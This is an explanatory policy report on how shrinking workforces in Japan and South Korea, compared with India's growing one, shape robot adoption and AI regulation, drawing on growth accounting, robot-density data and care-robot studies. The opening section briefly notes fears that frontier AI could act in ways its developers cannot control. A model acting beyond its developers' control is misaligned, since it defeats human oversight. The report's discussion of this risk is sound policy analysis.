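# Population aging, labor shortages and AI policy in Japan and South Korea, compared with India

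## Shrinking workforces and three kinds of AI rules

Japan and South Korea have some of the lowest birth rates and oldest populations in the world. Their working-age populations shrink every year, and both governments present artificial intelligence (AI) and robots as a way to keep factories, hospitals, farms and town halls running with fewer people. India's population is young and its workforce is still growing, so its government worries instead about finding jobs for new workers.

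These trends could affect how governments regulate AI. Much of the debate over regulation concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. American and Chinese companies build most of these models. Many researchers fear that they could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, or could act in ways their developers cannot control. Some want laws that require developers to test for these dangers and report what they find. A government that counts on AI to make up for a labor shortage may be reluctant to pass such laws. This is hard to test because the Japanese and South Korean governments also have other reasons to go easy on AI companies.

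### How far the workforces have fallen

The usual measure of how many people could work is the working-age population, everyone aged 15 to 64. It is crude, since many 17-year-olds study and many 68-year-olds work, but every country counts it. Its future size depends mostly on the total fertility rate, the number of children an average woman would have in her lifetime at current birth rates. Without immigration, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to stay the same size.

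For Japan, the fertility rate is the health ministry's latest figure, as reported by Jiji Press in *Japan 2025 Births Hit Record Low of 671,000* (2026). The working-age count comes from the monthly population estimates in the Statistics Bureau of Japan's *人口推計* (2026), and the 2040 projection from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare. For South Korea, the fertility rate is the final figure for 2025, as reported by The Korea Times (2026). The median age and working-age count come from The Korea Times' report on the 2025 census, *Korea's population slightly up in 2025 on immigration* (2026). The 2050 projection, reported by The Diplomat (2022), is an older one that the national statistics office based on 2020 data. India's entries are rounded estimates by the United Nations Population Division rather than national counts.

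| | Japan | South Korea | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fertility rate | 1.14 (2025) | 0.80 (2025) | about 1.9 |
| Median age | about 50 (2025) | 46.8 (2025) | about 29 |
| Working-age population | 73.29 million (March 2026) | 35.87 million (2025) | about 1 billion |
| Peak of working-age population | 1995 | about 2018 | expected toward 2050 |
| Projected working-age population | 62.13 million (2040) | 24.19 million (2050) | about 1.1 billion (2050) |

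In May 2025, Japan had about 61.1 million residents under 50 and 62.2 million aged 50 or older (Statistics Bureau of Japan, *人口推計*, 2025), so its median age was just over 50.

Japan's working-age population began to shrink a generation before South Korea's, but South Korea's is now shrinking faster. *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics* (2026), an OECD series republished in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, counts on a slightly different basis from the census. It shows South Korea's working-age population falling from 35.62 million to 35.25 million in 2025, a drop of 1%. The matching series for Japan shows a drop of a quarter of 1%. The Korea Daily's *Korea's population set to plummet back to 1970s levels* describes a later projection by South Korean statisticians, in which the country's yearly loss reaches 500,000 people by 2030 and only 16.58 million people of working age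 remain in 2072.

The slow decline in Japan's working-age population will not last either. People now in their early fifties form the country's largest five-year age group, at 9.8 million, and they will turn 65 between about 2036 and 2040. Over the same years, the 3.8 million children who were under five in 2025 will turn 15. Leaving aside deaths and migration, Japan will lose about 6 million people of working age, or 1.2 million a year, compared with 265,000 in the year to March 2026.

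Recent changes in births will have little effect on the working-age population before 2040, when children born in 2025 turn 15, but they matter a great deal for the 2050s. Japan's births fell below 680,000 in 2025, a level a national research institute had not expected until 2040, according to AFP's *日本の合計特殊出生率は1.14、過去最低更新 日本人出生数も過去最少の67万人* (2026). In South Korea, births rose 15.4% in the first half of 2026 and the fertility rate reached 0.88 in the second quarter, according to Financial News (2026).

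Immigration works faster. South Korea's total population grew slightly in 2025 only because the country gained 70,000 foreign residents while the number of nationals fell by 50,000, according to the census report in Financial News' *South Korea Enters the Era of an 'Aging Nation'* (2026). Japan's foreign population grew by 257,000 in the year to March 2026, to 3.8 million. Foreign residents in Japan are also much more likely to be of working age. In May 2025, 86% of them were between 15 and 64, compared with 59% of Japanese nationals.

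### Why a government treats the fall as an emergency

A shrinking population does not necessarily make a country poorer, but it alarms finance ministries because the costs of pensions, medical care and interest on public debt do not shrink along with the workforce that pays for them. Japan already has 49 people aged 65 or older for every 100 of working age, and South Korea has 30. The number of Japanese residents over 75, who need the most care, grew by 479,000 in the year to March 2026, so demand for nurses and care workers is rising while fewer people are available to do the work.

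Japan's *Basic Policy on Economic and Fiscal Management and Reform 2025* (Cabinet Office, 2025) cites a projection that the working-age population will fall by about 14.78 million, or a fifth, between 2025 and 2045. That is slightly more than Japan has lost in the three decades since the 1995 peak. The cabinet concluded that the economy must still grow by more than 1% a year after inflation to sustain public finances and social security.

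Growth accounting shows how hard that is. Economists use this method to split an economy's growth into the parts that come from more machines, from more workers, and from everything else:

output growth = productivity growth + (capital share × capital growth) + (labor share × labor growth)

Capital means assets such as buildings, machines and software. The capital share is the fraction of national income that goes to owners of capital, and the labor share is the fraction that goes to workers, so the two add up to 1. They serve as weights because, if firms pay for workers and machines roughly what each adds to output, the labor share also measures how strongly output responds to labor. With a labor share of two thirds, 1% fewer workers means about 0.67% less output. Productivity growth (in full, total factor productivity growth) is the output growth that remains after subtracting the other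 two terms. It reflects improvements such as better methods, organization and technology.

A loss of 14.78 million people from Japan's working-age population of about 73.5 million is a fall of 20% over twenty years, or 1.1% a year. Assuming a labor share of two thirds, as textbooks usually do, this would slow yearly economic growth by about 0.75 percentage points. By comparison, the government expects faster AI adoption to add 0.2 points to yearly productivity growth, according to a footnote in the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026).

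By the government's own estimate, AI would offset a little over a quarter of the drag from the shrinking workforce. Over the full twenty years, the shrinkage would leave output about 14% lower than with a stable workforce, and AI would restore about 4%. To grow 1% a year, Japan would need about 1.75 points a year from productivity and capital together, and AI is expected to supply roughly a ninth of that. The drag varies little with the assumed labor share, from 0.67 points at a share of 0.6 to 0.78 at 0.7.

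The choice of years matters much more. Japan's working-age population fell by only 0.36% in the year to March 2026, which implies a drag of 0.24 points, and a gain of 0.2 points from AI would nearly cancel it. In the late 2030s, when the large generation now in its early fifties turns 65, the fall approaches 2% a year and the drag exceeds one point. South Korea's working-age population is already shrinking by 1% a year, which implies a drag of about 0.7 points if the same shares apply there.

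The terms in the formula are added together, so an extra 0.2 points of productivity growth raises the total by 0.2 points whether the workforce is shrinking or growing. By this arithmetic, an aging country gains no more from AI than a young country would from the same improvement. But a shrinking workforce makes the government want that gain more, because without it the country would fall further short of its target.

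The largest of several omissions in this sum is that it counts people who could work, not people who do. Japan had 68.5 million people in work in July 2026, the same number as a year earlier, according to the monthly labor force survey in the Statistics Bureau of Japan's *労働力調査(基本集計)* (2026), even though the working-age population fell. Employers made up the difference by hiring more of the people available, including older people. Of those aged 15 to 64, 80.5% had jobs, or about 59 million people, so about 9.5 million workers must have been 65 or older. For now, then, the shrinking working-age population is not reducing the number of workers. That cannot last indefinitely, because four in five people of working age already have jobs, which leaves employers fewer to recruit each year. Hours matter too, since a retired engineer who returns three mornings a week counts as one worker but does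 much less work than a full-time employee.

The comparison also leaves out robots. The cost of a robot that lifts patients counts in the capital term, so setting the drag against the productivity figure alone understates what automation might do. The 0.2 points are a projection, and the calculation concerns total output, while most people feel changes in output per person. Because Japan's whole population is falling too, output per person will suffer less than total output. It will still suffer somewhat, because the working-age share of the population, by the health ministry's figures, will fall from 59.5% in 2020 to about 55% in 2040.

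A falling working-age population is also not the same as a labor shortage, which exists when employers offer more jobs than workers are willing to fill at current pay. A shortage can exist in one sector while people elsewhere look for work. South Korea is an example. In *The Lee Jae-myung Administration's Artificial Intelligence Promotion Policy*, Chang, a researcher at the Korea Labor Institute, accepts that AI may soften the effects of aging in the long term, but describes a severe employment crisis among the young now, as companies that expect AI to improve cut back on hiring. A government that focuses only on the population in 2050 can overlook graduates who are out of work in 2026.

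### Three kinds of rules

When a minister promises to lighten "AI regulation," the phrase can refer to laws with very different purposes.

Rules on use govern where and how AI or robots may do a task. For example, a traffic law might let a truck drive itself on certain highways only if a person watches it remotely and can stop it. The dangers are local and familiar, so the rule usually comes from the authority that has always handled them, in this case the transport ministry. Changing such a rule can speed up the use of AI as well as slow it down, because no company can run a driverless truck until a law permits it.

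Frontier safety rules require developers of frontier AI to test for, report and limit severe harms. A government might require a developer to check, before releasing a model, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and to send the results to a public office. The rules apply to a small number of large companies, many of them abroad, whether the model is used in a care home or a bank.

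Job-protection rules slow the replacement of workers by machines or set conditions on it. For example, a law could require a carmaker to negotiate with its union before robots take over an assembly line. India's Economic Survey for 2025–26, the finance ministry's yearly report, proposed an AI Economic Council to "calibrate the pace of AI adoption," in the wording of the Press Information Bureau's *AI@Work* (2026), and to match that pace to the country's schools and training. The proposal would be a job-protection rule if the council could hold back a technology until training caught up, but not if it only gave advice.

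A single statute can contain more than one of these kinds of rule, but the distinction matters because a shrinking workforce gives a government different reasons to care about each. A rule on use may directly prevent a care home from buying a robot it wants. A job-protection rule makes more sense in an industry that is laying off workers than in one that cannot find them. The effect of a frontier safety rule on a care home is much less obvious.

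### The claim in steps

The argument that links population decline to weak safety rules runs as follows.

1. The government describes the falling workforce as a national emergency.
2. It presents AI and robots as the remedy.
3. A remedy helps only once people use it, so any delay has a cost.
4. Officials therefore judge every binding rule by whether it slows the uptake of AI.
5. Frontier safety rules do badly by that test, so they come late, come without real penalties, or never come.

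The first two steps concern framing. The way a government states a problem makes some remedies look natural and others unattractive. A government could respond to a shrinking workforce by raising pay in the jobs people avoid, delaying retirement, admitting more immigrants, or accepting a smaller economy. Describing the decline as a shortage that technology can fill draws attention away from those options. Politics can do the same. AFP notes that people often propose immigration as a solution to Japan's decline, but that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants stricter controls on it. Investment in machines has fewer opponents and has long been part of Japan's response. EU-Japan Centre's *Robotics* (2026) describes robots and automated systems as one of the government's strategies against the labor shortage, and cites an OECD projection that employment in Japan could fall by 52% by 2100.

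The growth calculation gives a rough estimate of the output lost at the third step. If AI adds 0.2 percentage points to growth each year and its start is delayed by one year, output in every later year is about 0.2% lower than it would have been. For Japan, whose economy was about 600 trillion yen in 2025, that is about 1.2 trillion yen a year. Few laws would delay all use of AI for a whole year, though, and the loss from any particular rule depends on how much use it delays. A rule that removed a tenth of the expected gain would lower annual growth by 0.02 percentage points.

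The argument depends heavily on its fourth step. A ministry could remove the rules that keep robots out of care homes and, in the same month, require frontier developers to test their models, and the growth arithmetic is consistent with doing both. For the claim to hold, concern about uptake must also affect officials' decisions about rules for frontier developers. Officials might think all AI regulation slows adoption. They might fear that foreign developers will withhold their best models from a country with strict duties, or that the duties will hold back domestic companies trying to catch up. Evidence of each concern would appear in what officials say when they drop or soften a proposal.

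The fifth step allows for three outcomes that are easy to confuse. A country may have no frontier safety rules, soft law (guidelines and voluntary commitments without legal penalties), or a binding law whose penalties are small or do not yet apply. The claim is hard to refute with a single statute because any of the three outcomes fits it. Testing it therefore depends more on the reasons governments give and on how their choices compare with those of countries in a different position.

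India is a useful comparison because its government has no shrinking workforce to make up for. If labor shortages make governments reluctant to impose binding rules on AI developers, India's should be less reluctant. It should also be more willing than Japan's or South Korea's to slow AI down where jobs are at stake. If India's frontier safety rules turn out to be just as thin, labor shortages begin to look like a reason governments give for a choice they would have made anyway.

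## Before 2016: scarce workers, industrial robots and care robots

When workers for a job become scarce, employers compete for them and wages rise, which can make a machine that used to be too expensive worth buying. Suppose a welder earns 3,000 yen an hour and finishes ten joints in that time. Each joint costs 300 yen by hand, so the factory keeps the welder if a robot would cost 330 yen per joint. If a shortage raises the wage to 3,600 yen, a joint costs 360 yen by hand and the robot becomes cheaper. Robot makers can charge the most for machines that replace expensive labor, so their research tends to focus on jobs that employers struggle to fill.

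Labor shortages that aren't caused by aging can also lead employers to automate. *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) cites research showing that when the US government ended the bracero program, American farms that lost their temporary Mexican workers bought mechanical harvesters and switched to crops that machines could handle. It also cites a finding that metal plants adopted more automation in American cities that received fewer low-skilled immigrants in the 1980s. Immigration and automation are therefore, to some degree, alternative ways to deal with a labor shortage.

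The mechanism depends on wages being free to rise. They roughly are in a car plant, but much less so in a Japanese nursing home, because the government sets its fees.

### Aging and robots in 60 countries

The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people up to about 55 do most of the manual work in factories and that older people move into supporting jobs. As the population ages, manual workers become scarce relative to everyone else, and firms automate their tasks.

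To test this, they used counts of industrial robots in 60 countries from 1993 to 2014. They measured aging as the change between 1990 and 2025 in the number of people aged 56 or older for every 100 people aged 21 to 55. They included forecasts because a robot lasts about twelve years, so a firm buying one in 2013 has to think about whom it could hire in 2025. In countries where this ratio rose by 10 more than elsewhere, factories added about 1.6 more robots per thousand industrial workers over the period, compared with an average increase of about three. Aging accounted for about 35% of the differences between countries in how many robots they added.

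Acemoglu and Restrepo also considered whether the causation could run the other way, since a country with plenty of well-paid factory jobs might attract young immigrants and so age more slowly. They repeated the analysis using only the part of aging predicted by birth rates between 1950 and 1984, which later robot adoption could not have affected. The estimate was slightly larger. They also found that aging countries export and patent more automation technology, as one would expect if inventors respond to demand. They found no such link between aging and computers or hand-operated machine tools, which suggests that aging encourages the use of machines that replace manual workers rather than new equipment in general.

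The study's main sample excludes Japan because the definition of a robot in the international data for Japan changed in 2000, so the figures before and after are not comparable. The sample includes South Korea, which was both the fastest-aging country and the one that added the most robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo reran the analysis in several ways to limit the influence of such outliers. Some estimates shrank, but all remained statistically significant.

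Once Acemoglu and Restrepo accounted for the mix of ages, changes in population size did not predict robot adoption. On this evidence, a workforce that shrank equally at every age would give firms no special reason to buy robots, although ministers in Tokyo and Seoul usually cite a shrinking workforce. The study covers industrial machines, so it offers little guidance on robots in nursing homes or on AI that does office work, and they note how little research exists on automating tasks outside production.

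### Japan's robots came before its decline

Japan's history only loosely fits the idea that aging leads firms to adopt robots. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2022), in *Robots and Employment*, digitized surveys of Japanese robot makers going back to 1978. The number of robots per worker rose sharply in the 1980s, when the working-age population was still growing, but has been flat or falling since the 1990s, when that population began to shrink. They attribute the later decline to a shrinking manufacturing sector and to weak investment of all kinds, because capital in Japan earned low returns.

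This is a problem for the simple claim that a shrinking workforce brings in robots, but less of one for Acemoglu and Restrepo's version, since a factory owner in 1985 could already see that the country was getting older. Prices also mattered. Welding robots became steadily cheaper as robot makers adopted numerical control and replaced hydraulic drives with electric motors. Buyers were also concentrated in a few industries, with makers of electrical machinery and transport equipment, including cars, accounting for 68% of domestic purchases in 2017.

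Labor shortages have not revived Japan's robot market. Japanese factories installed 19% fewer robots in 2025 than in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), and the United States overtook Japan as the second-largest market after China. The federation, an industry body, does not expect a major recovery soon.

By the 2010s the Japanese government was promoting robots as social policy as well as industrial policy. The goals for the care of older people in its 2015 New Robot Strategy included lowering care workers' risk of back pain by using robots to lift residents, and raising the share of people who want robots used in care from 60% to 80%. In setting the second goal, the government treated public reluctance as something to overcome.

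From April 2013, Japan's health and industry ministries picked the care tasks for which they would subsidize robot development. From 2015, the central government gave prefectures funds to help nursing homes buy the machines, typically half the price up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000) per robot. By 2019, 43 of the 47 prefectures offered such subsidies. Carmakers had bought robots because the machines paid for themselves, but the government was trying to create a market for care robots.

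### Why South Korea has the most robots per worker

Robot density is the number of industrial robots per 10,000 people employed in manufacturing. South Korea's is by far the highest in the world. The density figures below come from the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* (2026), and the installation figures come from the federation's September release.

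| | Robot density, 2024 | Robots installed, 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,220 | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | 449 | just under 25,000 | −8% |
| Japan | 446 | 36,219 | −19% |
| United States | 307 | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| China | 166 | 354,000 | +20% |
| India | not listed | almost 10,500 | +15% |
| World | 132 | over 600,000 | +11% |

South Korea's robot density has grown by about 7% a year since 2019, which implies it was roughly 870 that year. Its factories have steadily installed around 31,000 robots a year over that period. The stock grows because they install more robots than they retire, and density would also rise if manufacturers employed fewer people.

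The federation's figures may not be comparable between releases. It put the world average at 162 for 2023, in *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024), and at 132 for 2024. The drop is probably due to the federation adopting new Chinese employment figures, which lowered China's density, and not to a fall in the number of robots.

Aging alone cannot explain South Korea's lead in robot density. Japan's population is older and has been shrinking for longer, yet its density is little more than a third of South Korea's. India's robot installations rose by 27% a year between 2020 and 2025, even though its workforce is still growing.

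South Korea's robot density is high partly because of what the country makes. Robots are better suited to making cars and electronics than clothing or food, and companies such as Hyundai, Samsung and SK Hynix dominate the country's manufacturing. Density is an average over all factories, so the mix of industries can change it a great deal. Suppose that in two countries, car and electronics plants use 3,000 robots per 10,000 workers and all other plants use 300. If 35% of factory workers in the first country are in cars and electronics, its density is 1,245. If the share in the second country is only 15%, its density is 705, even though plants of the same type are equally automated in both countries. The federation expects South Korean demand for robots to pick up in 2027 because of new investment by carmakers.

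Acemoglu and Restrepo found that aging countries adopt more robots even within the same industry, so the industry mix adds to the effect of age rather than accounting for it.

Union-negotiated wages may matter as well, because higher pay at a car plant makes a robot there a better investment. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that countries with more union bargaining, stronger employment protection and higher labor taxes adopted more robots, presumably because all three raise the cost of labor. This correlation across countries makes the explanation plausible for South Korea but does not establish it.

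### What robots did to factory jobs

A robot takes over some tasks, which reduces the need for workers. It also lowers costs, which lets the factory sell more and hire for the remaining tasks. Adachi and colleagues had unusually good data for measuring which effect is larger, because Japanese robot makers reported both the number and the value of the robots they sold, by use and by customer industry.

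Their method relies on industries buying different kinds of robots. In 1982, makers of transport equipment spent 46% of their robot budget on welding robots, while makers of electrical machinery spent 3% on welding and 76% on assembly. When welding robots became cheaper, carmakers benefited far more than electronics firms. For each industry, the researchers calculated an average robot price weighted by its initial mix of robots and compared changes in that price with changes in employment from 1978 to 2017.

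A 1% fall in the price of robots led an industry to use 1.54% more of them and to employ 0.44% more people. Output grew too, which suggests that cheaper production allowed firms to expand. Big buyers may influence robot prices, but the result held when the researchers left out the car and electrical industries, and when they used the prices of exported robots instead.

They also compared local labor markets and found that one additional robot per 1,000 workers raised employment by 2.2%, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo, using a similar approach, had found a fall of 1.6% in the United States. Japan may be a special case. It adopted robots very early and made them domestically, as a column on the study from RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, points out.

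The industry comparison removes any change common to all industries, so it shows that some industries grew relative to others, not that Japan as a whole gained jobs. The local comparison covers more of the economy, but the gains it measured were almost entirely in manufacturing. Both findings fit poorly with the idea that robots make up for missing workers. An industry that adds robots and then hires more workers produces more, which is good for growth, but it also competes harder for scarce labor.

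### Care robots: more staff or more work?

The labor shortage is especially severe in nursing homes. The health ministry expects Japan to be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040, and care has about twice as many job offers per applicant as the economy as a whole.

*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) covers 857 nursing homes that answered a national survey in 2017. About 26% of them had a robot, under a broad official definition. The most common type, in 15% of homes, was a monitoring system that alerts staff when a resident has fallen or left the bed. About 8% had devices that help staff lift residents, and 3% had robots for conversation or comfort.

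Comparing nursing homes with and without robots could mislead, because homes that struggle to hire may be the most eager to buy robots. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a home gets a robot but has no other connection to its staffing. They chose the number of robots that each prefecture planned to subsidize per nursing home. Prefectures with and without subsidies had similar populations and similar shortages of care workers, so a difference in staffing between them could plausibly come from the robots.

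By this method, adopting robots raised the number of care workers in a home by 28%, nurses by 39% and total staff by about 26%. Managers were also less likely to report trouble keeping staff. All of the growth came from non-regular employees, who have flexible and often part-time contracts. The number of non-regular care workers roughly doubled from an average of about 12, while the number of regular staff did not change measurably.

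These are very large effects for modest devices, and the simple comparison showed only 3% to 8% more staff in homes with robots. The researchers say hiring difficulties hide the benefit in that comparison, which is possible. But the survey counted people, not hours, so a home that replaced two full-time caregivers with four part-timers would appear to have grown. And a home that attracts part-timers from a nearby competitor does not reduce the national shortage. Stanford University's *How robots are easing Japan’s elder care worker shortage* (2026) presents the study, which a health policy journal published in August 2026, as evidence for other aging societies. The study is good evidence that robots did not push care workers out, but weaker evidence that they produced more care.

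In an earlier draft, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka also found lower monthly wages for regular nurses in nursing homes with robots. They took this as a sign of a lighter workload, though the nurses may not have seen it as a benefit.

Later data give more direct evidence on quality. In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2025) followed the same homes over time and found that robot adoption was associated with more staff, better retention, less use of physical restraints and fewer pressure ulcers. Workers also shifted their effort toward tasks that need human touch. However, robots that help residents move around were associated with more falls, according to a Cato Institute brief on the study.

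James Wright writes in MIT Technology Review (2023) that he spent more than 18 months on fieldwork in Japan, including time at a nursing home that was testing three robots meant to save staff time: Hug, which lifts people; Paro, a robotic seal meant to calm residents with dementia; and Pepper, a humanoid that was supposed to lead recreation. In a passage quoted in Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?*, Wright says staff had to move, clean and start up the robots, explain them to residents again and again, watch them in use and put them away afterward. The director concluded that none of them had saved enough labor. In a review of Wright's book, *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, Hundt (2024) notes that the robots also took over some of the moments that made the job meaningful, and that the home eventually returned them.

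The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. Wright observed a lifting machine and two social robots, while the most common robot in the national survey was a sensor that needs little attention once installed. The answers also depend on who is asked. In a 2020 survey by Eggleston and colleagues of more than 700 managers, 86% agreed that wearable lifting devices reduce physical strain on workers, whereas Wright reports that fewer than half of care staff in homes with robots found them useful.

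Still, Wright's account is a fair warning about policy. By 2018 the national government had spent more than $300 million on care robots, but only about a tenth of care institutions of all kinds had introduced one. Wright found that homes that bought robots often used them briefly and then locked them in a cupboard.

### Other remedies, and whether automation was a choice

While the government was funding robots, Japan filled far more jobs by other means, including employing older people. About 9.5 million people aged 65 or older were working in July 2026, roughly 26% of that age group. Raising the share to 30% would add about 1.4 million workers, more than twice the expected shortage of care workers, although many would want short hours and few would want to lift patients.

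More Japanese women are also working. If about 85% of men aged 15 to 64 have jobs, as in recent years, the overall rate of 80.5% implies that about 76% of women do, up from around 61% in 2012. South Korea has more room to raise employment, since roughly 70% of its working-age population had jobs in 2025. The gap with Japan is widest among women. Matching Japan's rate would add around 3.8 million workers, about as many people as South Korea's working-age population would lose in ten years at the 2025 pace.

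Immigration is already slowing the fall in Japan's working-age population. If newcomers have the same age mix as foreign residents generally, they added about 220,000 people of working age in the year to March 2026. Without them, the fall would have been nearly twice as large. South Korea's much smaller gain in foreign residents in 2025 offset less than a fifth of the decline in its working-age population.

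Japan admits foreign care workers through a visa created in 2019 and older agreements with Vietnam, Indonesia and the Philippines. Keeping them is harder. Many of the foreign nurses who passed Japan's national examination between 2008 and 2019 later left, citing the language, the workplace culture and the demands of the job. Eggleston and colleagues found no sign that robots changed whether nursing homes hired immigrants, so robots did not appear to be replacing foreign staff at that stage.

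None of these measures will be enough by the late 2030s, when Japan is on course to lose about 1.2 million people of working age a year. Immigration at the current rate would then cover less than a fifth of the loss, and most of the women and older people who want jobs may already have them. Automation is therefore necessary in the limited sense that Japan will find it hard to avoid raising output per worker, and machines are an obvious way to do so.

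Japan had much more choice about using care robots. In 2017, care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour, only 7% more than the average minimum wage of 902 yen. In most industries, a shortage this severe would have pushed pay up until more people applied. But the government sets nursing homes' prices, so it largely decides what care workers earn. The projected shortfall of 570,000 workers is less than 1% of the people now employed in Japan, and better pay could draw at least some of them from other jobs. It would also raise the cost of long-term care insurance every year as more people needed care, so a single payment of up to 100,000 yen toward a robot looks cheap by comparison.

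## 2016 to 2024: Society 5.0 and South Korea's first AI strategies

In January 2016 Japan's cabinet introduced Society 5.0, a vision for using robots, AI and networked machines across the whole country. The previous year's robot strategy had set goals for particular workplaces, such as nursing homes. South Korea's government published its own AI plans between 2016 and 2019. Japan's government partly described the shrinking workforce as an emergency and AI as the remedy, as both governments should have done by then if population decline drives AI policy. South Korea's government wrote mostly about economic growth and foreign rivals.

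### Five stages of society

The Government of Japan introduced the term Society 5.0 in a five-year plan, *The 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan* (2016). The number marks the society the government hoped to build as the successor to hunter-gatherer, agricultural, industrial and information societies.

The fifth stage connects the networks and data of an information society to the physical world, or in the drafters' terms merges "cyberspace" with "physical space." Sensors collect data from machines, roads and people. Software, often using AI, analyzes the data and uses the results to control robots and vehicles or advise people. On a farm, for example, a sensor might detect dry soil, and software might check the weather forecast and send a driverless machine to water one field but not the next.

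To build Society 5.0, the drafters proposed that ministries first improve 11 separate systems and then link them through a common platform with shared data formats. They chose transport, energy and manufacturing as the core systems because these would help to connect the others and improve industrial competitiveness. They put community care for older people in the next group.

Aging has a limited role in the plan. The cabinet wrote that the effects of Japan's falling birth rate and aging population were becoming more evident, and that this made connected intelligent systems "extremely important for shaping economic growth and a healthy, long-lived society." That passage does not mention a shortage of workers. Elsewhere the cabinet treated aging mainly as a source of rising social security costs and a threat to services in regions that were losing people. It mentioned labor shortages only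 in specific areas, such as farming and the upkeep of public infrastructure. Its list of Japan's most pressing problems put energy, resources and food ahead of the declining birth rate, the same order as in the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation's *Report on The 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan* (2015) a month earlier.

The passage that introduces Society 5.0 begins with industrial competition, listing Germany's Industry 4.0, the United States' Advanced Manufacturing Partnership and China's Made in China 2025. The drafters also hoped to turn aging into a commercial strength by exporting systems that Japan had tested on its own problems. Harayama (2016), a member of the council that had drafted the vision, presented it in *600 Trillion Yen GDP Target STI Policies for Moving Toward Society 5.0!* as part of a plan to expand the economy to 600 trillion yen.

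In 2018 Mayumi Fukuyama, a Hitachi manager who supported Society 5.0, wrote in a magazine of the Japan Economic Foundation that Japan's labor force would shrink from 77 million to 53 million by 2050. Those figures fit the working-age population better, since fewer than 70 million people in Japan had or wanted a job at the time. Fukuyama still described Society 5.0 as a growth strategy. She also reported that Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, counted the legal system among five "walls" that Japan had to break down to achieve Society 5.0.

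### Aging and rivalry in Japan's 2019 AI strategy

The labor shortage became more prominent in Japan's AI policy in 2019. That March the Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI, a government panel of 25 experts, published principles for AI. In the introduction, the council called Japan the first country to tackle many problems of a mature society, including an aging population, labor shortage and rising public spending, and described AI as "a key technology to rescue society from these problems."

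The panel's seven principles covered human rights and human judgment, education, privacy, security, fair competition, fairness and transparency, and innovation. Under the innovation principle, the panel asked the government to remove regulations that held AI back. It expected developers and companies to adopt their own principles and wanted countries to share the results in a "non-regulatory, non-binding framework."

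In the same short text, the panel appealed to aging and favored soft law, but it did not connect the two. It explained its international proposal by noting that many governments and companies were already discussing such principles and should reach a consensus quickly. The panel's makeup may also have contributed to its preference for soft law. Eleven of its members held posts at companies, including Toyota, Hitachi and NEC, and companies have reasons to prefer voluntary principles whatever the age of a country's population.

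Three months later the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, a council of ministers, adopted the government's main plan, *AI Strategy 2019* (2019). The ministers began by conceding that Japan was not competitive enough in AI and had fallen behind, while companies from the United States and China fought for the lead. Their four objectives were to train people, strengthen industry, develop technology that helps people of all backgrounds take part in society, and lead international networks in AI.

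The ministers measured industrial strength by output per hour of work, which in 2017 was $47.50 in Japan and $72 in the United States. They calculated that Japan's hourly output would have to grow by over 6% a year, before adjusting for inflation, to catch up with the United States, Germany and France in about ten years. If American productivity stood still, a little over 4% would be enough, so the rest allows for growth in the other countries. The calculation does not include the size of Japan's workforce, so the gap would have been the same with a growing population and the same hourly output.

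Aging mattered more when the ministers chose where to use AI first. They picked health and long-term care, agriculture, disaster resilience, transport and logistics, and the revival of regional towns. Their reasons included the shrinking workforce, the shortage of care workers, the age of Japan's farmers and a lack of people to maintain infrastructure. They left out manufacturing and finance, where a strategy aimed purely at industrial rivals might have started.

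Rivalry was the reason Japan needed an AI strategy, and aging largely determined what AI should do domestically. The ministers were also more cautious than the panel of experts, writing that aging and population decline "are not problems that can be solved with technologies such as AI," and that social systems had to change as well. *AI Strategy 2022* (Cabinet Office, Government of Japan, 2022) added a fifth objective, which concerned imminent crises such as pandemics and large disasters.

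### South Korea puts rivals first

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the British company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, in Seoul. Two days after the last game, the South Korean government announced 1 trillion won (about $850 million) in AI funding over five years. That December, under President Park Geun-hye, it issued a master plan for an "intelligent information society." President Moon Jae-in's government issued its own plan, I-KOREA 4.0, in November 2017.

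Both plans were about the "fourth industrial revolution," the idea that AI, data and networks are transforming the economy as steam, electricity and computers once did. The officials who wrote them wanted South Korea to lead it and to prepare its workers and schools for it. They included aging among the social problems the technology might ease.

The Government of the Republic of Korea's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives aging lower priority than trade and economic growth. Its account of the country's situation begins with the trade conflict between the United States and China, Brexit, and Japan's new controls on exports to South Korea, followed by weak demand for ships and cars and slowing economic growth. It discusses aging only after these, although it reports that the share of South Koreans aged 65 or older had risen from 7% to 14% in 18 years, compared with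 24 years in Japan and 73 in the United States.

South Korean officials described aging mostly as a source of growing demand for welfare. Moon opened the strategy with the story of an elderly man whose AI speaker alerted the emergency services when he collapsed at home and called for help. Another example was Dasomi, a care robot that starts a conversation when an older person has been silent for 30 minutes and calls a guardian after five hours without movement. These devices watch over people who live alone and might save care workers some time, but the officials did not present them as a way to make up for a shrinking workforce.

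The labor shortage that the South Korean government quantified in its strategy was of AI specialists, nearly 10,000 of them between 2018 and 2022. For workers in general, it feared a shortage of jobs. It cited a McKinsey estimate that South Korea would lose 7 million existing jobs and gain 7.3 million new ones. It promised a job safety net and included a robot tax in a list of legal questions to study. In a summary of the strategy for WIPO (2020), the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the government listed regulatory reform and the job safety net but did not mention aging.

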